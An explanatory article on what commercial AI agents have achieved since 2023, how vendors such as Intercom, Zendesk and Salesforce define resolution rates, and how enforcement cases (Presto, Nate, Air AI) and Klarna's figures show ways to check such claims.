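# What AI agents have achieved in commercial use since 2023, and how to check the claims

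## Commercial AI agents and the claims made about them

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools, choosing and taking several steps towards a goal. A tool is any software the model can call on, such as a customer database, a payment system or a web browser. Companies have sold agents, or products under that label, since 2023. As of December 2026, agents answer customers, write and test software, fill in web forms and make purchases through accounts people have connected to them. The companies that sell and use agents publish figures for how much of this work the agents finish with no person involved. Anyone who relies on such a figure to buy or regulate a product needs to know what was counted and who counted it.

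The word "agent" has no settled meaning. *Building effective agents*, a guide for developers from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, distinguishes agents from workflows. In a workflow, programmers fix the path in advance and the model fills in the steps, whereas an agent chooses each step itself based on the result of the last one. A support bot that always looks up the order and then drafts a reply is therefore a workflow. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) uses criteria that can be applied to real products, including at least three tool calls without step-by-step instructions and the ability to change something outside the conversation.

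Many products sold as agents would probably fall short of that threshold. The research and consulting firm Gartner (2025) uses the term "agent washing" for vendors who rebrand chatbots and older automation software. It estimated that only about 130 of the thousands of agent vendors were real, though its press release gives no method for the count.

### One request, from arrival to completion

The eligible share is the fraction of all incoming work that a company initially sends to its AI agent. When a customer asks a subscription company to refund a box that never came, for example, the company's software routes her message before it reaches any model. Some companies send every message to the agent, while others keep suspected fraud or legal threats for staff.

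Suppose this message is eligible. The model reads it along with the company's refund policy, then calls its first tool, an identity check. Intercom, a customer-service software company, gives the example of a one-time code by email or a security question in the documentation for its agent Fin. Once the customer passes, the model looks up her account and the parcel's tracking record. It reads each result as text before choosing what to do next. On Fin's product page, a subscription business describes much the same sequence, in which the agent checks billing dates, parcel scans and account status, then pauses the subscription, cancels it or pays a refund.

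The tracking record shows the parcel stuck in a depot. The policy allows a refund, so the model calls the payment tool, reads the confirmation and writes to the customer. If the record had shown a signed delivery, the agent might have passed the case to a member of staff. Handing over a case before the task is finished is called an escalation. Developers usually also add a stopping rule, such as a maximum number of turns through the loop, so that an agent that fails to finish the task doesn't keep calling tools indefinitely.

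A customer may close a chat with an AI agent because she is satisfied or because she has given up, so a closed chat does not prove that the agent succeeded. A repeat contact occurs when she returns with the same problem within a set period, which is a sign that the first answer failed. An accepted completion is a finished task that the customer, client or reviewer would accept without repair. The unassisted completion rate is the share of tasks given to the agent that end with no human doing any of the work. If an agent refunds the wrong amount and nobody checks, the task raises the unassisted completion rate but does not count as an accepted completion.

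A claim that an agent works with "no human" also has to be true of workers the customer never sees. The US Department of Justice alleges that the founder of the shopping app Nate used hundreds of contractors in a Philippine call centre to manually complete purchases that users believed were automatic.

### Assistance and delegation

Now suppose the company changes one setting, so that the model drafts the reply and suggests the refund, and a member of staff reads both, corrects any mistakes and presses send. The model and tools could be the same as before, but this is assistance, because a person does the work with AI help. The first version was delegation, because the agent did the work and a person at most supervised. ABC News' *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy* (2026) uses email to explain the difference. A chatbot helps with the wording, while an agent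 can in theory receive the message, work out an answer and send it.

People often cite evidence that an AI agent helps staff as if it showed that the agent could do the work alone. If support staff close more cases an hour when they work from an agent's drafts, part of that gain may come from staff catching the bad drafts. That result alone doesn't show what customers would receive without the staff. Nor does an agent's poor performance alone show that it can't help staff. An agent that botches half its refunds when unsupervised might still write drafts that save a skilled person an hour a day.

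Marketing for an AI agent can promise both that it will assist a person and that it will work alone. Wu (2024), in *Introducing Devin, the first AI software engineer*, presented the coding agent Devin as "equally ready to build alongside you or independently complete tasks for you to review". SiliconANGLE's *Cognition launches Devin, a generative AI-powered coding engineer* (2024) focused on the second use, contrasting Devin, which it said could carry out entire jobs, with GitHub's Copilot, which assisted a human coder. A customer's satisfaction with Devin as an assistant is not evidence that it can complete tasks independently.

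There are positions in between. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, sort agents by the role left to the user:

- At level 1 the user is an operator, who plans and drives the work and calls on the agent for help.
- At level 2 the user is a collaborator, who shares the planning and the tasks and can take over at any point.
- At level 3 the user is a consultant. The agent leads, and the user gives feedback and direction.
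- At level 4 the user is an approver, who hears from the agent only when it meets a blocker it can't resolve.
- At level 5 the user is an observer.

Level 1 is plainly assistance and levels 4 and 5 are plainly delegation. The middle is a matter of degree, so a claim about a product there has to spell out what the person did. (The bare number won't settle it, since rival scales exist. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of such definitions, includes one on which level 3 means co-equal collaboration, roughly Feng's level 2.)

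Feng and colleagues argue that autonomy is a design decision, separate from capability. A weak model that runs unsupervised on simple, well-defined jobs has more autonomy than a strong one that must ask before every action. So "fully autonomous" in an advertisement describes how somebody set the product up, not how often it gets things right.

Research on how people use AI has its own terms for this. Anthropic (2026) uses "augmentation" for collaborative use in which the AI complements the user's abilities. The usual opposite is "automation", where the AI performs the task directly. The two pairs of terms match only roughly. Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, conceded in Axios' *Anthropic's "index" tracks AI economy* (2025) that the line between fully delegating a task and "batting the ball back and forth" is subtle.

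### Realised, tested and projected capability

Realised capability is what an agent has been shown to do on live work, at a stated level of quality and with any human help counted. Live work means deployment, where the results affect real customers, code or money. Projected capability is what someone expects an agent to do, based on tests, trends, plans or forecasts.

A test result is firmer evidence than a forecast because it is an observation, but it is weaker than a result from commercial use because somebody chose the conditions. Test tasks tend to come with complete instructions and an answer that a grader can check, and live customers supply neither. That is a reason to expect worse results in deployment, but results can also be better there, because a company may give its agent internal documents and months of tuning that the tester didn't have.

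One common test measure is the time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do the tasks that a model completes half the time. A model with an eight-hour time horizon fails about half of the test tasks that take a skilled person eight hours, so the figure doesn't mean the model can reliably do a day's work.

Companies often present achieved and projected figures together. A customer story about Fin that Anthropic published includes a sentence claiming that the ability to take actions will move average resolution rates from 50% "to potentially 80". The 50% is presented as a current figure, though readers would still need to know what counts as a resolution. They could easily remember only the 80%, which is a projection.

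### Where the claims come from

Sellers see more of an agent's raw activity than anyone else. Intercom's *Fin 2* reported an average resolution rate of 51% across thousands of customers and millions of conversations, a number nobody outside the company could have computed. But a seller may see much less of what happened next, such as whether the customer rang a different department the following day. A high figure also helps sell the product. Anthropic describes pricing in which the customer pays only for successful resolutions, and reasonably reads it as a sign of confidence in the agent. Such pricing gives the buyer a reason to check, but it also means that a generous definition of "successful" raises the bill.

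In August 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission sued Air AI, which had advertised "conversational AI" that could replace human customer service representatives. The agency alleged that the company's marketing was deceptive, especially its promises about what buyers would earn (Federal Trade Commission, 2025). The case was settled in March 2026, according to AI Law Wiki's *News FTC Air AI Settlement 2026*.

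The company that uses an agent is best placed to judge it, since it has the wage bill, the complaints and the records of work that had to be redone. But it seldom publishes all of these, and it has investors to please and may have staff cuts to defend. Fortune (2024) reports the best-known claim of this type, from the Swedish payments company Klarna, that its chatbot was doing the work of 700 customer-service agents. This figure is a full-time equivalent, the number of full-time employees needed to do the same volume of work. It doesn't mean that 700 people left, or that 700 would have been hired.

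Measuring an agent's effect requires comparing the results with the counterfactual, which is what would have happened to the same work without the agent. A company can estimate this with a field experiment, a trial during normal operations that randomly assigns who or what gets the agent.

The same firm can also be both seller and user. Anthropic supplied the model for Intercom's Fin 2 and used Fin 2 for its own customer support.

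Surveys and consultancy reports cover many companies at once, but they are not based on direct observation of the agents' work. Gartner asked 3,412 webinar attendees how much their organisations had invested in agents, so the answers cover only spending, as reported by people interested enough to attend. Gartner also gains attention and clients from publishing such findings, and the same press release directs its clients to a report on how to avoid failure with agents. Its headline forecast was that companies would cancel over 40% of agent projects by the end of 2027, so its incentive is to publish a quotable number more than a flattering one. Staufer and colleagues warn that such reports are prone to conflicts of interest and hype.

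Independent testers pick the tasks, watch every attempt and can publish their methods. The Remote Labor Index, for example, gives agents freelance projects and reports an automation rate, the share of projects where the agent's work is judged at least as good as the paid professional's. Testers have the least to gain from any one product doing well, though a startling result in either direction brings them attention, and some depend on AI companies for early access. Testers normally can't see agents at work inside a business.

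Independent tests are also scarce. Staufer and colleagues found no information about third-party testing for 23 of the 30 prominent agents in their safety-focused index. Many test results come from the seller. For instance, OpenAI uses LifeVal, an evaluation it built, to track how well agents order groceries or book classes, according to *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (Forlini, 2026).

### The products, 2023 to December 2026

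The first customer-service products of this period mostly answered questions. Intercom's *Introducing Fin*, from March 2023, announced a bot on OpenAI's GPT-4 model that answered only from a company's existing help articles and passed harder questions to staff. Intercom expected customers to keep using its older software for actions such as cancelling an order. Shopping tools had similar limits. In the same month OpenAI gave ChatGPT "plugins" that connected it to Instacart, Expedia, Shopify and others, along with a web browser that could read pages but couldn't submit a form. ETCentric's *OpenAI Adds Browser, Plug-In and API Support for ChatGPT* describes an OpenAI demonstration in which ChatGPT found a recipe, put together an Instacart order for the ingredients and sent the user to the site to check out.

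Coding agents came next, with Devin in March 2024 and OpenAI's Codex in May 2025. They used a command line, an editor and a browser, as a programmer does. Meanwhile, customer-service products had begun to take actions as well as answer questions. In October 2024, Intercom moved its product Fin to Anthropic's Claude and described it as doing both.

Computer-use agents operate ordinary websites and programs by clicking and typing, as a person would. OpenAI's Operator was on the market by mid-2025, and ChatGPT Agent and Perplexity's Comet browser by the end of that year. Staufer and colleagues record that ChatGPT Agent required the user's approval at checkout, while Comet, once started, continued without such approval steps. In their index, 24 of the 30 agents came out or gained major agentic features in 2024 or 2025.

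Personal agents reached a mass market in the autumn of 2026. Meta launched Muse on 8 September, and OpenAI followed with Dots on 29 September. *Meet OpenAI's "dots"* (Fried, 2026) explains that the user gives a dot a goal and sets limits on what it may do alone, and it then works in the background on its own cloud computer. On 2 December OpenAI opened Dots to subscribers paying $20 a month. In one example from OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, a dot notices a price cut on a television the user has already bought, checks the shop's price-match policy and starts a refund request once the user approves. *OpenAI brings its always-on Dots AI agents to ChatGPT Plus users worldwide* (Keverenge, 2026) reports that American subscribers can approve a dot's purchases through ChatGPT Wallet, so they may no longer have to do the buying themselves, as they did in 2023.

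A result from one year may not hold in another, even if the product's name stays the same. Fin has run on GPT-4, then on Claude, and now, according to Fin's own site, on an in-house model, Apex 2.0. A 2023 test that found Fin unable to issue a refund would have been correct at the time but useless to a buyer in 2026. Past successes may also no longer hold, because a seller may switch to a cheaper model or change the harness, the software that supplies the model's tools, instructions and memory and handles retries.

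Dots launched on GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's most powerful model at the time. About two months later, in November, OpenAI began sending some of their tasks to models that need less computing power, including GPT-6.1 Terra, Forlini reports. A trial of Dots from launch week and one from December may therefore have tested different systems, and readers can't tell unless they know each trial's date, model and harness.

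## What a success rate counts and who did the work

Suppose a company receives 1,000 support requests in a month. Its software sends 600 to an AI agent and the other 400 to staff. The agent closes 450 and escalates 150. Within a week, 90 of the 450 customers return with the same problem. A reviewer then reads the other 360 conversations and finds 30 in which the agent gave a wrong answer that the customer didn't notice or didn't bother to dispute. That leaves 330 requests that the agent handled properly.

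The company could report any of four success rates for that month, and the arithmetic behind each would be correct:

| Score | Calculation | What the score means |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 450 / 600 | Requests sent to the agent that closed without an escalation |
| 60% | 360 / 600 | The same, minus customers who came back within a week |
| 55% | 330 / 600 | The same, minus the wrong answers the reviewer found |
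| 33% | 330 / 1,000 | Correct answers that lasted, as a share of everything that arrived |

Let N be the number of requests, E the number the agent receives, H the number it escalates, R the number of repeat contacts, and W the number of wrong answers among the rest. The 75% is (E − H) / E, and the 55% is (E − H − R − W) / E. Multiplying the 55% by the eligible share, E / N, gives the 33%.

Which score to use depends on the decision. Someone comparing two agents on the same queue needs the 55%. A finance director who wants to know how much support work the agent has taken over needs the 33%, though even that probably overstates the agent's share, because the requests an agent can close tend to be the short ones. The 75% is the easiest to produce, since nobody has to follow up with a customer or read a transcript.

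The eligible share matters because a company can raise the first three scores without improving the agent. If it sends the agent only 200 password resets next month and the agent gets 190 right, the 55% score rises to 95%, but the share of all requests that the agent gets right falls from 33% to 19%.

The number of repeat contacts a company counts depends on how long it waits and where it looks. A three-day window will miss some of the 90, and the company will count a customer who gives up on the chat and phones instead only if it links its phone and chat records. Escalations are easier to count, and researchers measured them in a field experiment at Alibaba. A full-time-equivalent figure, such as Klarna's 700 agents, isn't a rate, so nobody can calculate any of the four scores from it alone.

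All four scores also leave out anyone who worked on the 450 requests behind the scenes. If contractors in another country had typed every reply, 75% would still be the correct share of requests closed without a handover, but the unassisted completion rate would be zero. So a buyer has to ask separately how many people worked on the requests, whoever employs them.

### What vendors count as a resolution

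Intercom, Zendesk and Salesforce all publish definitions of a "resolution". In June 2026, Salesforce agreed to buy Intercom, which had renamed itself Fin after its agent, for about $3.6 billion (Salesforce, 2026). *Salesforce closes Fin and weighs a $2bn Listen Labs deal* (Dina, 2026) reports that the deal had closed by 10 September. Fin's help pages still use the Intercom name, and their definition of a resolution differs from the one Salesforce uses for its own agent.

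Intercom counts two kinds of resolution for its AI agent, Fin. In a confirmed resolution, the customer replies with something like "that helped". In an assumed resolution, the customer leaves after Fin's last answer without asking for more help. According to Intercom's FAQ, a customer who leaves frustrated with the answer also counts as an assumed resolution, which Intercom charges for, unless Fin detected the frustration and escalated the conversation.

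Intercom doesn't count a reply to a greeting as a resolution, or a chat in which the customer ignores a clarifying question from Fin. It also deducts a resolution if the customer later returns to the same conversation for more help. As worded, though, the rule still counts a customer who opens a new chat or phones instead, so Intercom would deduct only some of the 90 returning customers in the example.

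Intercom's rules on staff involvement are looser than a buyer might expect. Once Fin has answered, a member of staff can join the conversation and Fin still gets the resolution, provided the customer hasn't asked for further help. There is also a setting that makes Fin collect information before it hands over. If a customer asks for a person, gets a request for details instead and goes quiet, Intercom marks the conversation as resolved and bills for it. (This is hard to square with a promise on the same page that an explicit request for a human at any point means no charge.)

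*Fin's flawed resolution assumption*, a post on Intercom's community forum, describes one buyer's check of 40 tickets that involved Fin over four weeks. Intercom had marked 16 as resolved, a rate of 40%. The buyer read those 16 and decided that Fin had not solved 9 of them, which leaves 7 out of 40, or 17.5% (the post gives 12.5%, apparently a slip). One customer's 40 tickets can't establish how Fin performs elsewhere, but any buyer with access to the transcripts can do the same recount in an afternoon.

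Zendesk applies a stricter test before it charges. It waits for 72 hours without a follow-up from the customer, and then a language model reads the conversation and judges whether the agent satisfactorily resolved the request. Zendesk calls the conversation a "verified resolution" if it passes and a "contained resolution" if it fails. Atlassian's *About customer service agent resolutions* sets a similar standard. The agent must give a complete answer, with no handover and no work item created for staff, and a language model must judge that the agent resolved the conversation. A model that reads only the transcript can detect an evasive answer, but it can't confirm that a refund reached the customer's bank.

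Salesforce waits for much less time. When Salesforce announced its Agentforce Help Agent in June 2026, it promised no charge if the customer "asks for a human or walks away unhappy". A Salesforce executive, Prasad Raje, later gave the formal definition to Martin, in *Complete Guide to Agentforce Pricing Options*. A session is a resolution if it meets three conditions:

- The user and the agent exchange at least two turns of messages.
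- The user's final feedback is not explicitly negative.
- Either the session ends without the user escalating to a human, or the final feedback is explicitly positive.

If the customer then stays silent for two hours in a chat, or ten minutes on a voice call, Salesforce considers the inquiry resolved and bills $2. Martin asked about a customer who closes the tab and goes to a competitor. Raje replied that Salesforce has "no visibility into why or what they do next". So the buyer pays for an unhappy customer who leaves, unless she first complains or asks for a human. Under a literal reading of the third condition, an escalated session also counts if the customer leaves positive feedback.

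In Salesforce's training unit *Monitor Agent Metrics and Scores*, the "abandonment rate" on its dashboards includes sessions that timed out, by default after two hours. The same two hours of silence could so appear as an abandonment on a dashboard and as a resolution on a Help Agent bill. "Success rate" there means the share of interactions with action steps that finished without errors, so it measures whether the software ran. The unit's invented example, a resort's booking agent, has a success rate of 71% and an abandonment rate of 27%, and only 38% of its sessions count as "deflected", meaning that they ended without an escalation.

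Salesforce also reported that Agentforce had resolved 70% of 4.3 million inquiries on its own help site, but the announcement doesn't define "resolved". Salesforce's guide to the site's metrics defines a resolution as an interaction that ended without a handoff to a human, and the company tracks customer-confirmed resolutions separately. If the 70% is based on that definition, it corresponds to the 75% in the example, which still includes repeat contacts and wrong answers.

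### Changes to the formula

Two of these vendors changed how they calculate their headline rates in mid-2026, and both rates rose with no change to the agents.

Until 18 May, Zendesk's "automated resolution rate" was the number of verified resolutions divided by all conversations. Zendesk (2026) then added contained resolutions to the numerator and kept the denominator the same. If a company has 1,000 conversations, of which 400 are verified and 150 contained, its rate rises from 40% to 55%. The extra 150 are conversations that the checking model did not pass. Zendesk told customers they might notice an increase, and relabelled up to two years of past conversations to match. A customer's chart should therefore show no sudden jump, but a percentage copied into a board paper in April isn't comparable with one from June.

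Intercom instead changed the denominator of its resolution rate, the share of conversations involving Fin that Fin resolved. Sher's *Update to Fin performance metrics* explains the change with an imaginary company that had 1,000 conversations. Fin was active in 750 of them and resolved 250. In another 250 of the 750, the company's own settings sent the customer elsewhere before Fin had a chance to answer. Intercom used to divide 250 by 750, for a resolution rate of 33%. It now excludes the redirected conversations and divides 250 by 500, for a rate of 50%. The involvement rate, the share of all conversations that Fin took part in, falls from 75% to 50%. Intercom multiplies the two rates to get its "automation rate" (unrelated to the Remote Labor Index measure of the same name), which is 25% under either method.

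The new method is defensible. If a company tells Fin to pass every legal threat to a lawyer, those handovers reveal little about how well Fin answers questions. But the excluded group also contains customers who asked for a person before asking anything else, and a buyer predicting staffing needs has to count them. Intercom moved existing customers to the new definition in the first week of July 2026 but left their existing custom reports on the old one. A company could therefore find both 33% and 50% in its records for the same month, under the same name.

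The automation rate is Intercom's most useful figure for a finance director, but it is accurate only if Intercom can see all the requests. Intercom explains that the automation rate equals the resolution rate when the involvement rate is 100%, which can happen when Intercom isn't seeing the customer's full support volume. In the opening example, Intercom would report an automation rate of 75% if it saw only the 600 requests sent to the agent, instead of the 45% it would report if it saw all 1,000.

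### What payment per resolution does to the definition

A vendor paid per resolution has a reason to avoid obvious failures, because it earns nothing from them. This kind of pricing also produces better records, which a buyer on a flat monthly fee might not get. Intercom lets buyers look up every conversation it charged for, and Salesforce offers turn-by-turn transcripts if a buyer disputes a bill.

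When a customer stops replying, the vendor's own rule decides whether the case counts as resolved. If it does, Intercom earns $0.99 or Salesforce earns $2. *Salesforce's new prepackaged service agent gets progressive disclosure right*, a trade commentary, warns that people will game a measured outcome once money depends on it, and advises buyers to get the definition of a resolution in writing. A written definition only partly solves the problem. Raje told Martin that the transcripts would let a buyer verify that Salesforce had applied its rules correctly, but a case where a frustrated customer left in silence would pass that check and still count as resolved.

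Buyers can correct for this by working out the price per correct answer. In the example, 450 closed requests at $0.99 each cost $445.50, or $1.35 for each of the 330 correct answers. If all 90 returning customers had come back to the same conversation, Intercom would have deducted their requests from the bill, and the price per correct answer would have been $1.08. At $2 per closed request, with no deductions, it would be $2.73.

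A bill is also a poor guide to the success rate, because vendors don't always charge for the same thing they report. Zendesk charges only for verified resolutions, a stricter count than the one on its dashboard. Intercom charges for more than its resolution rate includes. Its $0.99 fee is for an "outcome", which can be a resolution or a "procedure handoff", where Fin follows steps the buyer set up to end with a handover to a human or another automated workflow. Such a handoff may well be worth 99 cents if Fin has checked the customer's identity and collected photographs of a broken chair. But Sher's *Fin AI Agent reporting* also describes an "outcome rate" that adds these handoffs to the resolutions, and a reader could easily mistake it for the share of customers who never needed a person.

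### Presto Automation

Vendors publish the definitions above, so buyers can read them. Presto Automation, an American restaurant technology company, reported a rate for Presto Voice, its product for taking drive-through orders, but investors didn't know how the rate was defined. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices what companies tell investors, set out the facts in a January 2025 order settling the case, *In the Matter of Presto Automation Inc* (2025).

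Presto told investors that Presto Voice eliminated human order taking. It reported "automated order completion" rates of 95% to 99% at its largest customer's restaurants, and "non-intervention" rates above 95%. Both rates measured how often orders were completed without help from restaurant staff. They did not account for help from the off-site workers Presto had contracted in places including the Philippines and India.

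The first version of Presto's own technology reached restaurants in September 2022. Speech recognition software transcribed the driver's words for an off-site worker, who entered the order, and the software then read the confirmation aloud to the customer. The SEC found that this version needed a person for every order. In June 2023 Presto began to pilot a more advanced version that could complete some orders alone, but workers still entered about 70% of orders, so the unassisted completion rate was about 30%, up from zero in the first version.

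Presto's executives knew the terms were a problem. In October 2022, one of them warned colleagues not to use "automation rate" with customers because it implied a lack of supervision "which isn't true". In January 2023, another objected that Presto was telling investors about 95% accuracy without disclosing that "AI is doing NONE of the work and all orders are processed by humans".

The earlier completion rates came from a supplier, Hi Auto, and Presto passed them on to investors without verifying them. Until September 2022, every unit Presto had deployed ran on Hi Auto's technology. Presto's executives knew that people supported the system to some extent, but the SEC found that they did not understand in detail how much human work its performance required.

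Presto corrected the record only after it learned of the SEC's investigation. In November 2023 it disclosed that more than 70% of orders needed a human agent. In December it explained that this figure applied only to the few pilot locations, and that in most other locations all orders needed one. It also disclosed that non-intervention rates at restaurants using its own technology averaged 85% and reached 95% only at certain locations, so the headline number no longer held even under Presto's narrow definition.

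An analyst who covered Presto's stock had assumed that the rates referred to any human intervention, and learned from the November filing that they did not. Presto agreed to an order to cease and desist from further violations, without admitting or denying the SEC's findings. The SEC (2025) imposed no civil penalty, citing the company's cooperation and remedial efforts.

### Nate

The case against the shopping app Nate concerns a more direct claim. All of the authorities' allegations against its founder, Albert Saniger, are still unproven, and he has pleaded not guilty.

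Nate promised to complete a purchase on any shopping site after a single tap. In a civil complaint filed in April 2025, the SEC (2025) alleges that an investor asked Saniger in February 2020 about the failure rate "in terms of when a human needs to get involved", which is almost exactly the right question. Saniger allegedly replied that success ranged from 93% to 97%, and was above 99% on the sites that mattered most. He attached conditions, such as looking at "the automation piece only" and ignoring declined credit cards and items out of stock. According to the complaint, people were completing virtually all orders manually at the time. In June 2021, the month Nate closed a funding round of about $34 million, an employee allegedly told Saniger on Slack that the automation rate was "essentially zero".

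Testing the app would not have revealed who did the work. The SEC alleges that one investor's employee made a trial purchase, which appeared to work. It also alleges that Saniger kept engineers on standby during demonstrations and gave them a "VIP" list of potential investors' email addresses so that workers could rush those orders through. *Tech CEO Charged In Artificial Intelligence Investment Fraud Scheme*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York, makes similar allegations and adds that Saniger restricted access to an internal dashboard showing the automation rate, claiming it was a trade secret. The SEC says Nate did partly automate its purchases from the autumn of 2021, but with simple bots that could handle only the websites they had been trained on.

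Nate closed in January 2023, and the SEC puts investors' losses in the tens of millions of dollars. Saniger faces one count of securities fraud and one of wire fraud. *The First Real Test*, published by the law firm Quinn Emanuel in June 2026, described the criminal case as still in its early stages, with pretrial motions due in September and a status conference set for 5 November 2026. The firm considers it the first case about AI disclosures to head for trial instead of settling, so a verdict would test how far the law reaches.

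### Air AI and other enforcement

Of the three cases, Air AI's is the closest to a claim about today's customer-service agents, but it contains the least evidence about what the product could do. According to the FTC, the company sold software that it said could replace human representatives, along with business coaching and licences to resell its services. Most of the August 2025 complaint alleges that Air AI told buyers they could earn back tens of thousands of dollars within days or months, and promised refunds that it rarely paid. Some buyers lost as much as $250,000. The FTC also alleged that Air AI misrepresented its services' performance, but the agency's announcement includes no figure for how many calls the software could handle alone.

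In a March 2026 settlement, the FTC proposed an order with an $18 million judgment. The order suspends most of that because the company and its operators couldn't pay, leaving $50,000 for consumer relief. It also bans them from selling business opportunities and from making earnings claims without adequate evidence.

Lawyers call exaggerated claims about AI "AI washing", after "greenwashing". The law firm Quinn Emanuel traces US enforcement against it to March 2024, when two investment advisers settled with the SEC. Delphia paid a penalty of $225,000 and Global Predictions paid $175,000. The former head of Kubient, an advertising technology company, later pleaded guilty in a case over an AI fraud-detection product and was sentenced to a year and a day in prison. None of these cases involved agents. Quinn Emanuel argues that the SEC is applying the same principles it used against the blood-testing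 company Theranos.

These cases are a poor basis for estimating how often agents secretly depend on people, because regulators pursue the claims that look worst. Most of the technology is also old. The alleged fraud at Nate ran from 2019 to 2022, before companies began selling the current kind of agent. The first version of Presto's own system wasn't an agent by any useful definition, since a person entered every order. A product that relies on hidden workers can still be useful. Presto's restaurants may have been happy to have another company's staff take their orders, even though investors thought the restaurants were buying something else.

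### What investigators could see

The decisive evidence in the Presto and Nate cases came from inside the companies. The SEC had Presto's internal messages and knew the terms of its agreement with Hi Auto. In the Nate case, the authorities cite the Slack message, the restricted dashboard and the instructions to engineers. A restaurant manager would have seen only that orders arrived without her staff's help, consistent with the non-intervention rate, and an investor who bought trainers through Nate's app would have seen only that they arrived in the post.

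Buyers can still get closer to that evidence than a demonstration allows. They can place test orders without warning, from accounts the vendor has no reason to recognise, and time them. Saniger allegedly told one investor that Nate processed an average order in 10 seconds, and the SEC says manual processing would have taken substantially longer. Buyers can also ask for a contract that gives them access to the logs and requires the vendor to disclose everyone who reads, types or approves anything during a task, including a supplier's staff. According to the SEC's complaint, the investor who questioned Saniger had a pitch deck Saniger had approved, a trial purchase Saniger had arranged and Saniger's written answer.

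## Checking the figures a company publishes about its own agents

When a company uses an AI agent with its own customers, outsiders can't check the results directly because they don't have the transcripts, but they can compare the company's claims with its accounts. Klarna is a good case to try because it has published figures about its customer-service assistant since early 2024. It listed its shares in New York in September 2025, so it now also reports its costs every quarter.

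### Klarna's claims from 2024 to 2026

In February 2024, Klarna announced that its assistant, which runs on OpenAI's technology, had held 2.3 million conversations in its first month of worldwide use. The company said the assistant was handling two thirds of its customer service chats and doing the work of 700 full-time human agents. It also said that customers were as satisfied with the assistant as with people, that they resolved their errands in under 2 minutes instead of 11, and that repeat inquiries had fallen by 25%. Klarna expected the assistant to add $40 million to its profit that year.

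Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, explained some of these figures in a CBS News interview, *Klarna CEO says AI can do the job of 700 workers*. Klarna employed no customer service agents itself but bought the service from outside suppliers. The average number of the suppliers' workers it needed had fallen from 3,000 to a little more than 2,000. The $40 million was a projection of how much less Klarna would pay those suppliers that year than it had budgeted.

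In May 2025 Klarna admitted that service quality had suffered and began recruiting people again. CX Dive (2025), a trade publication, reported that the company wanted them for "empathy, expertise, and real conversations". The same month, Klarna (2025) announced that customer service costs per transaction had fallen by 40% in two years while satisfaction held steady.

On an earnings call in November 2025, Klarna (2025) raised its estimate for its assistant to the work of 853 full-time jobs and a saving of $60 million. In February 2026, Fortune (2026) reported the company's claim as 800 full-time agents and did not explain the lower number, which may just be rounding. Klarna (2026) published its annual results that month with no figure for the assistant, only group measures such as revenue per employee.

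Readers also need to check which assistant a claim is about. In November 2026, Klarna announced a personal assistant for WhatsApp and iMessage (*From returns to restaurant bookings*, 2026). This "Klarna AI-assistant" is a different product from the company's customer-service assistant.

Some of Klarna's later figures may be the first month's results repeated. In May 2025 a spokesperson told CX Dive that response times had improved by 82% since launch, that customers resolved their issues in under two minutes and that repeat issues had dropped by 25%. All three figures match those of February 2024, since a fall from 11 minutes to 2 is 82%. If Klarna had measured again, at least one of them would probably have changed in 15 months. The original 25% was already weak evidence, because after one month Klarna could count only the customers who had come back within a few weeks.

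### How to compute a full-time equivalent

Suppose an AI agent handles C conversations a month. A person would have spent t hours on each, and a full-time employee has h hours a month for this work. The full-time equivalent is then C × t / h.

For Klarna's first month, C was 2.3 million. With t at the full 11 minutes and h at 160 hours, the formula gives a crude estimate of about 2,600 people, nearly four times Klarna's figure of 700. Getting 700 with the same h requires a t of about 3 minutes. That could well be right, because support staff often handle several chats at once and the 11 minutes may include time spent waiting. Klarna may also have left out conversations that the assistant passed to a person. Nobody can reproduce the 700 without knowing which values of t and h Klarna used.

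The choice of t matters most when the AI agent gets the simple questions. An analyst told CX Dive that Klarna's assistant handles what the company calls the "easy stuff". If a company sets t to the average for all its old chats, including long disputes over a missing refund, it will overstate how much work the agent took over.

By Siemiatkowski's numbers, the assistant handled two thirds of the chats but reduced the need for staff by only 700 out of 3,000, or 23%. An agent's share of conversations can therefore be much larger than its share of the work. Some of the gap may come from phone calls and emails, which the chat figure excludes. The rest probably comes from the chats left to staff taking longer.

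Full-time equivalents also don't measure how many jobs were removed, since a growing company may give the agent only its extra work. At Klarna, the people doing this work were employed by suppliers, which may have moved them to other clients or let them go. Siemiatkowski told CBS News that Klarna's 2022 layoffs of about 800 employees had nothing to do with the assistant and included no customer service agents. In November 2025, CX Dive (2025) described Klarna as having laid off customer service representatives, which doesn't fit his account.

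Nor does the rise from 700 to 853 show that the assistant got better. It is an increase of 22% over about 20 months, and Klarna's active users grew by 32% in the last 12 of those months alone. An agent that handles a constant share of a growing workload will do the work of more people each year with no improvement at all. Klarna put the assistant's share at two thirds both at launch and in May 2025. (The wording did change, from two thirds of "chats" to two thirds of "all customer inquiries". If Klarna meant that literally, the assistant had taken on a larger share of the whole, but the company may just have been speaking loosely.)

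### The $60 million saving

On the November 2025 call, Siemiatkowski did not say what period the $60 million saving covered or what baseline it was measured against. Divided by 853 full-time jobs, it comes to about $70,000 per job. If the saving is annual and counts only supplier bills, that is what Klarna would otherwise have paid a supplier for one person for a year.

Klarna's accounts give a rough upper limit for that price. The company spent $240 million on customer service and operations in 2023, and Siemiatkowski says it needed about 3,000 outsourced agents that year. That is at most $80,000 per agent, and less if the budget also paid for other operations. So $70,000 is possible but looks high.

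Klarna's original 2024 figures, $40 million in savings and 700 jobs, work out to $57,000 per job. By the second announcement, the figures had risen by $20 million and 153 jobs, or about $131,000 for each extra job, far above the ceiling. Exchange rates and a part-year forecast could explain some of this, but probably not all. The two savings figures therefore probably do not measure the same thing.

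If the $60 million is the total for the 20 months since launch, the saving would be $36 million a year, or about $42,000 per job for 853 jobs and $51,000 for 700. Those amounts are more plausible. CX Dive also reported the claim as money the agent "has saved", which fits a running total. On this reading, Klarna's annual saving was slightly below the $40 million it forecast in 2024, and the $60 million is larger only because it covers a longer period. Klarna could resolve the question by stating the date from which it counted the savings.

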